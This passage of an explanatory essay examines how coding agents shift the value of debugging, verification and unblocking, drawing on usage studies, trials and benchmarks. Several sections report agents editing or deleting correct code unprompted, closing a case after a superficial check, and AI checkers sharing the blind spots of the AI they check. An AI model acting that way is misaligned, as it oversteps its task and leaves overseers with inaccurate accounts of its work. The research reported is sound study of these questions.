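Similar success rates don't make lawyers and engineers interchangeable, because their tasks can be very different. The lawyer may need a script that works once on a folder of contracts, while the engineer may be changing a payment system that thousands of people depend on. Success at either task counts the same in these rates, which are simple shares of sessions, without the adjustments that Anthropic made when comparing levels of expertise.

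Still, the results fit the idea that agents have made small programs easier to write, as in the earlier example of nurses writing software for clinics. Both groups' success rates rose over the seven months, and the five-point gap between them did not change. Better models seem to have helped people with and without a software job about equally, at least on the tasks each group chose.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in finding that people in any occupation can use it well. It also used models to judge the sessions. It reports that these models agreed with a stronger reference model in more than half of the sessions, which is a modest standard. It says many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable check.

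### Why fewer sessions went on fixing code

The share of sessions used to fix broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, the largest change. The share for operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for data analysis and document writing doubled from about 10% to 20%.

The falling share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing code is not necessarily bad for people who hope to make a living by debugging, because the number of those sessions may still have risen. If total sessions grew by more than 74% between October and April, people opened more sessions to fix code in April than in October. Anthropic says the proportion of GitHub projects that use coding agents has more than doubled since the end of 2025. If Claude Code sessions had also doubled, the number for fixing code would have risen by about 15%.

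Some of the fall in fixing's share of sessions also comes from growth in operating, analysis and document work. Among all other sessions, fixing fell from about 43% in October to 32% in April. If it had stayed at 43%, growth in those three categories would still have reduced its overall share to about 26%. That accounts for roughly half of the fall, and the rest needs another explanation.

One possibility is that there were fewer bugs to fix, since better models make fewer mistakes and people who get working code the first time don't need to ask for a repair. But in 2025, just before this period, Google's DORA team surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that teams using more AI were more likely to have to withdraw or patch changes after release, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. This makes the explanation less convincing but doesn't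 rule it out, because the models have improved since.

Agents may instead be repairing their own errors during other work. Each session has only one label, so if Claude builds a feature, breaks something and fixes it ten minutes later, the whole session counts as writing code. A year earlier, the person might have found the fault the next day and opened a second session to fix it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Any resulting repairs didn't require a person to start fifty debugging sessions. Other repairs may have moved to agents that run without anyone replying to them, which the study leaves out.

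If agents were absorbing the easy repairs in this way, the repairs people still bring them should be harder. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the value of the average fixing session rose by about 32%. However, the value of building sessions rose by 43%, so people may just be giving agents bigger jobs of every kind.

The third explanation is a change in who uses Claude Code. The fastest-growing groups outside software were management, sales and legal occupations, and people in these jobs may have less old code to maintain. The mix of tasks does vary with who is working and when. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that debugging APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, is among the Claude Code tasks that drop most at weekends, while the design of AI agents and work on games rise. But newcomers without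 a technical background don't necessarily debug less. Among Anthropic's non-technical staff in August 2025, debugging, which included fixing network problems, made up 51.5% of Claude Code use.

These explanations lead to different predictions, which the following data could test.

| Main cause of the fall | Same users, followed over time | Repairs inside other sessions | Faults after release, per change |
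|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bugs | Open fewer fixing sessions | Fall | Fall |
| Agents repairing their own errors | Open fewer fixing sessions | Rise | Could go either way |
| Different users | Fix as often as before | Little change | Little change |

Anthropic already has much of the data for the first two tests. It could follow the people who were active in both October and April, and count how often a failed software test leads to another edit in all types of sessions. The third test requires records from the companies that released the software.

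The value of debugging skill depends on the answer. If there are fewer bugs, there is less debugging to do. If agents repair their own errors, people are needed only for the faults that agents miss, which may be both rare and expensive. If the users have changed, an individual engineer may be debugging as much as ever.

### An earlier snapshot from inside Anthropic

In August 2025, shortly before the sessions in the large study began, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and examined 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, reported by 55% of respondents, while 42% used it daily to understand existing code and 37% to build new features.

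This 55% and the later 19% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that debugging collapsed. The survey counted people who debugged with Claude at least once a day, while the later study counted sessions whose main purpose was debugging. Even within the company that August, the two kinds of measure gave different rankings. Building new features came third in the survey but made up the largest share of transcripts, at 37%.

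In the interviews, people described delegating work that was easy to check, self-contained, low in stakes or boring. They mostly kept high-level design and choices that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. One engineer kept the design work and delegated everything else possible, "from new feature development to debugging". Another delegated throwaway debugging code to Claude but personally handled anything that was conceptually difficult or needed a very specific kind of debugging. These engineers, at least, were already delegating routine debugging as well as implementation, but not the more difficult cases.

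People were also handing more planning to Claude. Between February and August 2025, the share of transcripts involving code design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. Over the same months, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 per transcript, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Even so, more than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

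Most staff reported spending a little less time on each kind of task with Claude, but some reported spending much more. Those who spent more time generally said they had to debug and clean up Claude's code or work to understand code they hadn't written. Anthropic suspects that the people who saved time gave Claude tasks they could check quickly. If so, choosing tasks carefully and limiting their scope would help people avoid debugging later.

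Several staff members worried that they would lose the ability to supervise Claude. One said that people who debug a hard problem by hand learn how the system works by reading a lot of documents and code that don't help solve the problem. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the person doesn't learn this. In a later trial, developers who had used AI did worse on a quiz about the code, which gives this worry some support.

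These answers came from employees of the company that makes the tool and were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to reply. The transcripts avoid that problem but show only the relative frequency of tasks.

### How much agents lead at the AI companies

By the second half of 2026, the leading companies were publishing figures on how much of their work agents did with little direction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the companies allocate computing power. On the first of these, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated Claude led 26% of its AI research and development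 in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, AI made 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind as of September. But only 11.9% of pull requests were fully autonomous, meaning that people had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1% still needed somebody to set the direction, correct the course or rewrite an important part. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, concluded that some components of AI research were becoming automated, but that humans remained involved and research as a whole had not significantly accelerated.

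That 88% shows that people took part in most changes, but not how much they contributed. A pull request on which an engineer sent three short replies counts the same as one where the engineer rewrote the core of the program. The typical Claude Code session, with about four rounds, might not have counted as autonomous by this standard either, although a session and a pull request aren't the same unit.

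Anthropic estimated who led a piece of research work, while Google counted rounds of instruction on a piece of code, so their respective figures of 26% and 11.9% don't show that Anthropic's agents are twice as independent as Google's. An agent could presumably lead a project even if a person intervened several times.

A person can steer a pull request from beginning to end while an agent does most of the debugging. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and enhance its successors.

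### Work that crosses job boundaries

Agents also change how people divide work among themselves. From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees. The company gave its staff broad access to AI tools but didn't require their use. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that the researchers observed people at work two days a week and interviewed about forty employees in engineering, product, design and operations.

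Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that people began to take on work that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. People outside engineering started "vibe coding", which means describing to an AI what a program should do and letting it write the code. Scientific American reports that some of these programs were incomplete and that engineers ended up helping colleagues finish them.

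People in other occupations succeed nearly as often as engineers in Anthropic's data, but they may still rely on engineers to resolve problems that appear after the session. Suppose the clinic's product manager builds the rescheduling page herself. The agent's tests pass, she writes that it looks great, and the session counts as a verified success. The next morning the page fails with the real calendar, and an engineer spends the afternoon finding out why, which her transcript doesn't show.

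If this is common, easier coding creates demand for debugging by engineers who didn't write the code and may never have heard of the project. Much of that help is probably informal, so a manager who looks only at an engineer's assigned tasks will see an afternoon with little output. The engineer's skill has produced more for the company, but a pay review may not reflect that.

At Anthropic, by contrast, engineers seem to have received fewer questions from colleagues. One employee sent 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer regretted that junior colleagues came by less often but conceded that they got better answers and learned faster. The non-technical staff who used Claude for debugging were presumably solving problems they would once have taken to an engineer. So an agent can both increase and reduce the unfinished work that colleagues send to an engineer. Two companies,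 one of which makes the agent, are too few to establish which effect is usually larger.

The Berkeley researchers describe their work as in progress, and it covers the tools of 2025. But their account of blurring job boundaries is consistent with usage data from Perplexity. Yang and colleagues found that requests to the company's agent crossed occupational boundaries more often than requests to its search product, and included kinds of work that the same users hardly ever attempted with search.

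Taking on other people's tasks also made the working day fuller. Employees sent prompts at lunch and between meetings, and kept several agents running while they did something else. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the pattern from his own work and called the productivity boost exhausting. Multitudes, a company that measures software teams, studied more than 500 developers and found that those using AI merged 27.2% more pull requests but also made 19.6% more commits outside their usual hours. Its report doesn't prove that AI caused either change. If it did, people are doing some of the extra reviewing and repairing in the evening rather than in the hours they used to spend writing code.

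People don't always move towards reviewing when coding gets easier. A 2025 Harvard Business School working paper co-written by Manuel Hoffmann indicates that AI can lead open-source developers to spend more of their time writing code and less on managing projects, including reviewing other people's contributions. Hoffmann's explanation is that they can now do more by themselves and have less need to deal with others. Open-source developers can often choose their own tasks, whereas a company can assign somebody to review. Where nobody assigns reviewers, reviewing can become scarcer and more valuable while people spend less time on it.

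## Debugging and checking code that agents wrote

Debugging usually takes five steps: reproducing the fault, finding its source, explaining it, fixing it and confirming the fix. At the clinic, a developer can reproduce the duplicate reminders by booking an appointment for a made-up patient, moving it from Thursday to Friday and counting the messages. Four go out instead of two. An appointment that isn't moved produces the correct two, so a developer who didn't know that the complaining patients had all moved their appointments could try for hours without seeing the fault.

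The extra messages could come from the calendar, the reminder program or the phone company, which might be sending everything twice. To narrow this down, the developer looks at the list of appointments that the reminder program receives. The list contains both Thursday and Friday, so the phone company is probably not the cause.

An explanation of a bug has to account for everything the developer has seen, and a good one also predicts something new. If the program ignores the mark on cancelled appointments, patients who cancelled and never rebooked should be getting reminders too. Nobody has complained about that, but the developer searches the message records and finds several cases. These cases support the explanation and reveal a second problem, which the hasty fix of blocking repeat messages would not have solved.

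The repair takes one line, but confirming it takes longer. The developer repeats the original experiment, runs the older tests to check that ordinary reminders still go out, and adds a new test to catch the fault if it returns. The clinic then watches for complaints for a week, because real patients do things that a made-up patient doesn't.

Agents are good at much of this. They can create the test patient, read thousands of lines of records, write the fix and rerun the tests in minutes. They have more trouble when they can't get to the evidence, such as a receptionist's memory of a phone call, or when nobody has written down what the program is supposed to do.

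### When nobody on the team wrote the code

People who wrote a program usually know where to start looking when it fails. They remember which part they were unsure of and why they gave up on a simpler design. When an agent wrote the program, possibly nobody has that knowledge. An agent can explain the code, but unless somebody kept the record of the original session, it has to infer the reasons for the design from the code alone.

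*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested how well people understand code they build with an agent. Fifty-four computer science students built a website. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot and had to write the code themselves or adapt general examples. Among agent users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. Agent users were better than chatbot users at extending their code afterwards without help, but only because more of it worked to begin with. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, chatbot users were better at extending their code.

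A working program is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the person who submitted it could repair it. Some students seem aware of this gap in their own skills. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students on a course where pairs directed agents to build software, and where agents made 76% of the commits. Of these students, 61% believed they could write instructions that would get the result they wanted, but only 36% believed they could tell whether the code was correct, and 55% did not believe they could debug an error without help.

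### The cost of checking

The most ambitious argument that checking will gain value comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare what it costs to have a machine do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result. In slightly simplified notation, the cost to automate a task is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

where H is how much information the task demands, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private knowledge, such as a firm's records of past faults. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task. The cost to verify is

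c_H = w × t / S

where t is how long it takes for the truth about the result to emerge, S is the checker's experience and w is the checker's pay, which rises with experience. Computing power doesn't appear in this formula at all.

At the clinic, the time a check takes, t, is a few seconds for the rule that moving an appointment must free its old slot, and three months for the rule that the number of missed appointments must fall. An experienced clinic manager might see after a week that the scheme won't work, which is why the checker's experience, S, is in the denominator. But a checker with twice the experience and three times the pay costs 50% more per check.

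In the model, agents' work on a task adds to real output only if automating the task costs less than a person's wage and checking the work costs less than the task can justify. If agents can affordably do 60% of tasks and people can affordably check 40%, at most 40% of tasks can meet both conditions. If more computing power raises the share agents can do to 80%, that limit stays at 40%, and the gap between what agents can do and what people can check grows from 20 to 40 percentage points. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use unchecked work in that gap, because each firm keeps the gains while other people bear part of the damage.

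They also disagree with Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb about what people will still contribute. They expect agents to learn to judge payoffs, and they think the lasting limit is the time people have to check agents' work. Someone who judges one agent's work well can't do the same for a hundred agents at once.

Catalini and colleagues offer no measurements for their theory, and part of their conclusion follows from their definitions. They reclassify a check as execution once it becomes a unit test, which is an automatic test of one small piece of code, so "verification" covers only what nobody has yet managed to automate. That remainder needs people by definition, but it could shrink. Their formula also has no term for AI that speeds up checking. They argue that using AI this way creates false confidence, because an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI that did the work.

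Many practitioners have reached a similar view without the theory. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) reports on a June retreat in Switzerland, where the consultancy and the software writer Martin Fowler brought together senior technologists for 40 informal sessions. The most frequent observation was that agents produce code, tests and specifications far faster than any organisation can come to trust that output. The report also describes bottlenecks other than verification. In some teams, developers produce much more but projects take as long as before, and it attributes this to slow decisions and unclear specifications.

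Company data also point to a bottleneck after coding. Chen and Stratton found that adopting agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but found no statistically significant rise in completed tasks and could rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks had not become larger either, judging by how long a statistical model predicted each would take. CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for software teams, analysed 28 million runs. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, activity rose 59%, but the median team got 7% less through to its main program, and the share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

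### Speed now, complexity later

Poor checking can also slow down later work. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor users often store instructions for the agent in a file with a recognisable name, so the researchers used this file to identify the projects and estimated when each had adopted Cursor from the date the file first appeared. Most had done so between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers compared changes in these projects with changes in 1,380 others that had not adopted Cursor but had a similar history of activity and contributors over the previous six months.

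In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months, the gain had disappeared. But warnings from static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by 30% and stayed up, and code complexity rose by 41%. He et al. estimated how each month's warnings and complexity related to later speed, and found that projects slowed as both accumulated.

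Complexity probably makes debugging harder too. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, users understood their code better when the agent wrote simpler code. If agents write hard-to-follow code, a team may need more debugging skill to get the same result.

The Cursor study is a limited guide to the present. A warning isn't necessarily a fault, and half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so many had few people to review the code. The models were also much weaker than current ones. Newer models may write cleaner code, but they let people add far more of it before anyone has looked at the first batch.

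### What METR has found since 2025

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the trial that sceptics of AI coding have cited most often. In it, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025 (uncertainty range 2% to 39%). That result is now out of date. In a repeat that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, ten participants from the first trial took 18% less time with AI than without it and new recruits took 4% less, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero (METR, 2026).

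METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long a single task had taken.

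In a later survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked how much more value AI helped them create. It asked about value because people who have AI also choose different tasks. O'Reilly reports that the answers came to between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. However, METR has found such estimates unreliable before.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) asked every participant to speed up the same model-training script. People working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from the better model alone. Timing the script checks most of the result, so participants had little need to read the code to know whether they were making progress. Work without such a measure is harder. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)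 tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

Taken together, METR's results give no reason to think that checking still cancels out what experienced developers gain from agents. They provide less evidence about who will be able to do the checking in ten years.

### Learning to debug when an agent does the work

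Developers traditionally learned to debug by fixing their own mistakes. Anthropic ran a randomised trial, published in January 2026, of how AI assistance affects this learning. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it, and half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

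The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic suggests that the people without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

Scores in the AI group varied with how people used the assistant.

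| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86 | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65 | 22 |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 39 | 19.5 |
| Began with one or two questions, then left all the code to it | 4 | 35 | 22 |
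| Had it debug and check their code | 4 | 24 | 31 |

The people who had the assistant debug their code scored lowest and took the longest. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked the assistant to debug may already have been struggling. The trial also tested people only minutes after they first used a new library. It can't show whether the gap in scores lasts, or whether it grows when an agent does the whole task and the person never opens the file.

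If the effect does last, the skill could become scarcer just as more people need it. Agents increase the amount of code in use and let people outside engineering add to it, while fewer people get the practice that would teach them to find its faults. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, in which automating the routine work that used to train beginners reduces the number of future experts. Participants in several sessions at the Thoughtworks retreat raised the same fear, that senior engineers will work only with agents and juniors will lose the hands-on work that develops good judgment. A fall in junior hiring would make the shortage worse. People who can already debug would benefit, though the shortage would take years to develop because today's experienced engineers won't quickly lose their skills.

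Deliberate practice could make up for some of the loss. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, built faults into the AI that 917 students used in an introductory programming course in Auckland. Students described a program in words, a model wrote it, and hidden tests checked it. If the code failed, the student saw it unchanged. If it passed, the system usually added a small fault, such as a loop that started one place too late, before showing it to the student. The students knew the AI was likely to make mistakes, but the system didn't tell them which kind they were looking at.

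When the first faulty program in a session contained a planted fault, 68% of students edited the code and 31% wrote a new prompt. When the fault was the model's own, 45% edited the code and 52% wrote a new prompt. Often the student's prompt was wrong, for example asking the AI to reverse part of a list when the task was to sort it. The next attempt succeeded in 90% of cases with planted faults and 51% of cases with the model's own. Pădurean and colleagues warn that this does not show planted faults are inherently easier, because the system planted them only after the student had already obtained a correct program.

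The students said the exercise gave them useful practice in reading and debugging code, but the study can't show that they improved, because it had no comparison group that took the course without planted faults. The students also never had to notice for themselves that something was wrong, because tests failed when there was a fault, but at work the hardest faults are often the ones that tests don't catch.

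### Agents that do the debugging

The case against paying for debugging skill is that agents are acquiring it. Much of the recent evidence concerns incidents, which are failures in software that people are using. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared ways of finding the root causes of 90 incidents. OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, scored 77.2 out of 100 for naming the right cause first. The best agent that researchers had designed for this work scored 53.3, which was lower than the 65.3 scored by a model that was asked only once and could not investigate further. General progress in models seems to have improved performance on this task more than years of specialised design did.

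Companies that run large systems report similar progress. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning in the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Within 14 minutes, an agent had ruled out competing explanations, found that customers were affected and recommended what to do. The engineer on duty read the report, made the decision and typed one sentence. Almost 97% of the agent's actions only read information, so the team could let it investigate freely and restrict the few actions that changed anything.

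Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that agents used to settle on a cause too early, search too narrowly and rewrite large amounts of code when undoing the latest release would have been enough. They report that their company's new agent found and mitigated every fault in a benchmark based on real incidents. One customer found that the agent handled half of its incidents from start to finish, well short of the benchmark score. Mitigation is also less than a full repair. Undoing a release stops the harm, but somebody still has to find out what was wrong with the release.

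Some of these systems learn from the experts whose work they take over. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes an agent that Microsoft uses to investigate faults in its cloud databases. The agent learned how to investigate from records of more than 1,300 incidents, and engineers can correct it as it works. Catalini and colleagues argue that the better experts document what they know, the less anybody needs to ask them, and they call this the Codifier's Curse.

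Agents do much worse when they can't look for evidence themselves. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), models had to work mainly from written incident reports, and they often repeated the symptom as if it were the cause. When file uploads failed, one model blamed a problem with the "backend service, API, or database", but the real cause was a changed setting in the system that distributes traffic between servers. Even with access to the evidence, agents can mistake coincidence for cause. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described Claude as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at separating causation from correlation.

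These results suggest that skill in searching records and tracing ordinary faults is losing value quickly, at least where an agent has access to the system. The falling share of Claude Code sessions spent on fixing code is consistent with this, though it could have other causes.

### Checking without reading the code

People may also need to read less code because they can test what it does. Participants at the Thoughtworks retreat said none of them could say how many faults manual review catches. They described alternatives, especially for replacing old systems. A team can record what the old program does and require the new one to do the same, or run the new one on real past data. To check the tests themselves, the team can plant faults and count how many the tests catch.

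The clinic could run last month's calendar through the reminder program and look at the messages it would have sent. Even someone who can't read code would notice the duplicates.

Evidence on faults that reviewers missed supports measuring code over reading it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' attempts to make open-source software faster. Only 11% of the changes came with a speed test. The researchers reran 30 changes that reviewers had accepted and found that 18 delivered what they promised, three fell short, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did with inputs that no test covered. Timing the code would have exposed the nine failures, but the 14 changes in behaviour are harder to catch because somebody would have had to think of those inputs first.

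Automatic checks can also stop agents from changing correct code. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to review and fix five pull requests that needed no fixes. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code unnecessarily in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. Better models were therefore no more likely to leave correct code alone in this test. When a separate checking program reported no problems to the agents, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests are a small sample, but the check made a very large difference.

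### Is it a fault, and does it matter?

A checker can only look for problems that somebody has defined. Agents are much better at finding the code that produces a behaviour than at judging whether that behaviour is acceptable to users.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, tested a simple version of this judgment in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They gave agents 200 real reports of bugs that the code's maintainers had already fixed. The agents should have changed nothing except perhaps tests and documentation, but they changed working code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Some never tried to reproduce the bug, and others found that it was gone and edited the code anyway.

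Instructions helped only when they made clear that changing nothing was an acceptable result. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the fault first left the rate at which it correctly made no change at about 65%. Adding that it could stop if there was nothing to fix raised the rate to 80.5%. But the same instruction made results worse when Gloaguen and colleagues tried 150 cases where an earlier repair had been wrong or incomplete. Sonnet made a meaningful change in only 29% of these cases with just the bug report, and in 19% with the added instruction. Giving another model more time to think made no significant difference in the main test.

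The clinic could easily run into the second problem. Suppose somebody has already applied the hasty fix, and an agent then receives the original complaint about duplicate reminders. The agent moves a test appointment, sees that no duplicate arrives and closes the case. The one reminder that does arrive is for the wrong day, but the complaint was only about duplicates.

In a larger study, *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents look for the faults that people care about. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025, identified 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, and had agents search the old versions. Agents found less than 1% of those bugs when asked to examine a whole project at once, but the best agent found 20.8% when working through a few files at a time.

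A panel of AI judges found that 84% of the agents' reports that matched none of the maintainers' fixes described real problems. The panel agreed with a human grader 93% of the time when both reached a verdict. But Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs that agents found would still be unfixed in ten years.

Agents more often reported small logic errors, such as a wrong comparison, while maintainers more often fixed programs that failed to handle a kind of input they were supposed to accept. The clinic's problem with moved appointments is an example of such a failure to handle input. Different agents also found similar types of bugs, and repeated runs of one model overlapped several times more with each other than with the maintainers' fixes. This gives some support to Catalini and colleagues' worry that when AI checks AI,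 the two may share blind spots.

The maintainers' choices are an imperfect standard, because they may have fixed the faults users complained about most and missed serious ones that nobody had noticed. Even so, searching for faults has become cheap. The best search cost $1,185 for all 20 projects and produced 8,285 reports. But if a developer needed ten minutes to decide whether each reported fault was worth fixing, the decisions would take about 1,380 hours.

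Such decisions don't always require an engineer. The clinic's receptionist can say that a reminder for a cancelled appointment is unacceptable, and may know better than any developer how much trouble it causes. But only someone who understands how the program stores its data is likely to suspect that one booking could silently disappear when two patients take the same slot within a second of each other.

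## Unblocking agents that get stuck

Some agents stop before they have produced anything to check. Unblocking one can take a minute or an afternoon, and the best person to do it isn't always an engineer.

### Why agents stall

Missing access is the simplest reason an agent gets stuck. Besides access to the calendar system, the clinic's agent may need permission to send real text messages. An engineer without the authority to grant this access has to know the organisation well enough to find out whom to ask. Technical skill helps mainly to keep the permission narrow, for example by letting the agent read appointment times but not the medical notes beside them.

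An agent may also lack a fact. It can search every file it has access to without learning that the front desk keeps ten o'clock free for emergencies, because nobody ever wrote that down. Unlike the receptionist, most engineers don't know this either. Other missing facts are technical, such as how the rescheduling page looks on an old phone that the agent can't control.

Agents sometimes get stuck on a decision that only a certain person is allowed to make, such as whether a clinic's patients can change appointments on the same day. Allowing this may leave a doctor idle for an hour. An agent can estimate the cost, but the clinic's manager is accountable for the decision. Someone with technical skill may still have to explain the options to the manager.

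Finally, an agent can keep repeating a wrong approach. Suppose reminders go out an hour late because the calendar is set to the wrong time zone, but the agent keeps changing the reminder program. Somebody has to notice that all its attempts rest on the same false assumption, which takes much the same skill as debugging. Long sessions make this problem more likely. Models have usually summarised their earlier work when they ran out of room for it, and OpenAI says each summary can leave out why a fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can keep notes instead, which should help it avoid repeating failed fixes.

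### When agents ask and when people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists the most common reasons Claude Code stops, based on 500,000 completed turns that Claude classified. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for credentials or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%.

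Choices and approvals made up almost half of the stops, but many of them may not have needed anyone's authority. Anthropic's categories don't separate choices that take technical skill, such as how to store appointments, from those that take knowledge of the patients, such as whether to send one reminder or two.

In 32% of interruptions, people corrected Claude or supplied technical context it lacked, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In many of these cases, Claude presumably kept working when it should have asked for help. If so, people have to notice the stalls that call for technical skill without being asked.

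Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They also let Claude act without any manual approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people watching for trouble instead of approving every step. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which people interrupt more often.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it can partly detect its own uncertainty, but it may still ask at the wrong moments.

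*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask questions when they need to. It used 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps created by removing information, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One task was to count "quick pit stops" without any definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that targeted one of the gaps.

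The Ask-F1 score penalises agents for asking too few questions and for asking needless ones. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of questions that target a gap and R is the share of gaps the agent resolves. An agent that resolves four out of five gaps but asks 50 questions, of which only four target a gap, has an R of 80% and a P of 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

The table gives the results for the coding tasks, in percent. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

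| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved (R) | Questions on target (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 |

On the database tasks, the best model, Opus 4.6, fell from 90.7% to 39.3%.

The design magnifies these drops because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would pass only about 41% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, so the results don't show how often agents stall in ordinary work. The models date from early 2026, and their successors may ask better questions. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward based on Ask-F1, it got better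 at both asking questions and finishing tasks, and the gains carried over between coding and database work.

In a further test, Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps when it had to ask its questions without access to the database, compared with 61% when it could explore the database first. Agents therefore can't raise most of these questions before they start, so somebody has to be available while they work.

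### How many agents one person can keep going

Suppose an agent works for two hours between stalls, and each stall takes a person ten minutes to clear. The person can clear six stalls an hour and each working agent causes half a stall an hour, so one person can keep at most about twelve agents working. If stalls become half as frequent, the limit rises to about twenty-four. In general, the limit is T / c, where T is an agent's working time between stalls and c is the time a person takes to clear one.

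A person can reach this limit only if the stalls arrive one after another, as if scheduled. If they come at random and take varying amounts of time to resolve, standard queueing theory implies that a person with twelve agents will have only 9.6 working on average. The average stall then lasts about 30 minutes, because agents have to wait their turn. With six agents, it lasts about 15 minutes, but the person has no agents to unblock more than half the time. Companies that can't leave agents waiting will need more people than the limit suggests.

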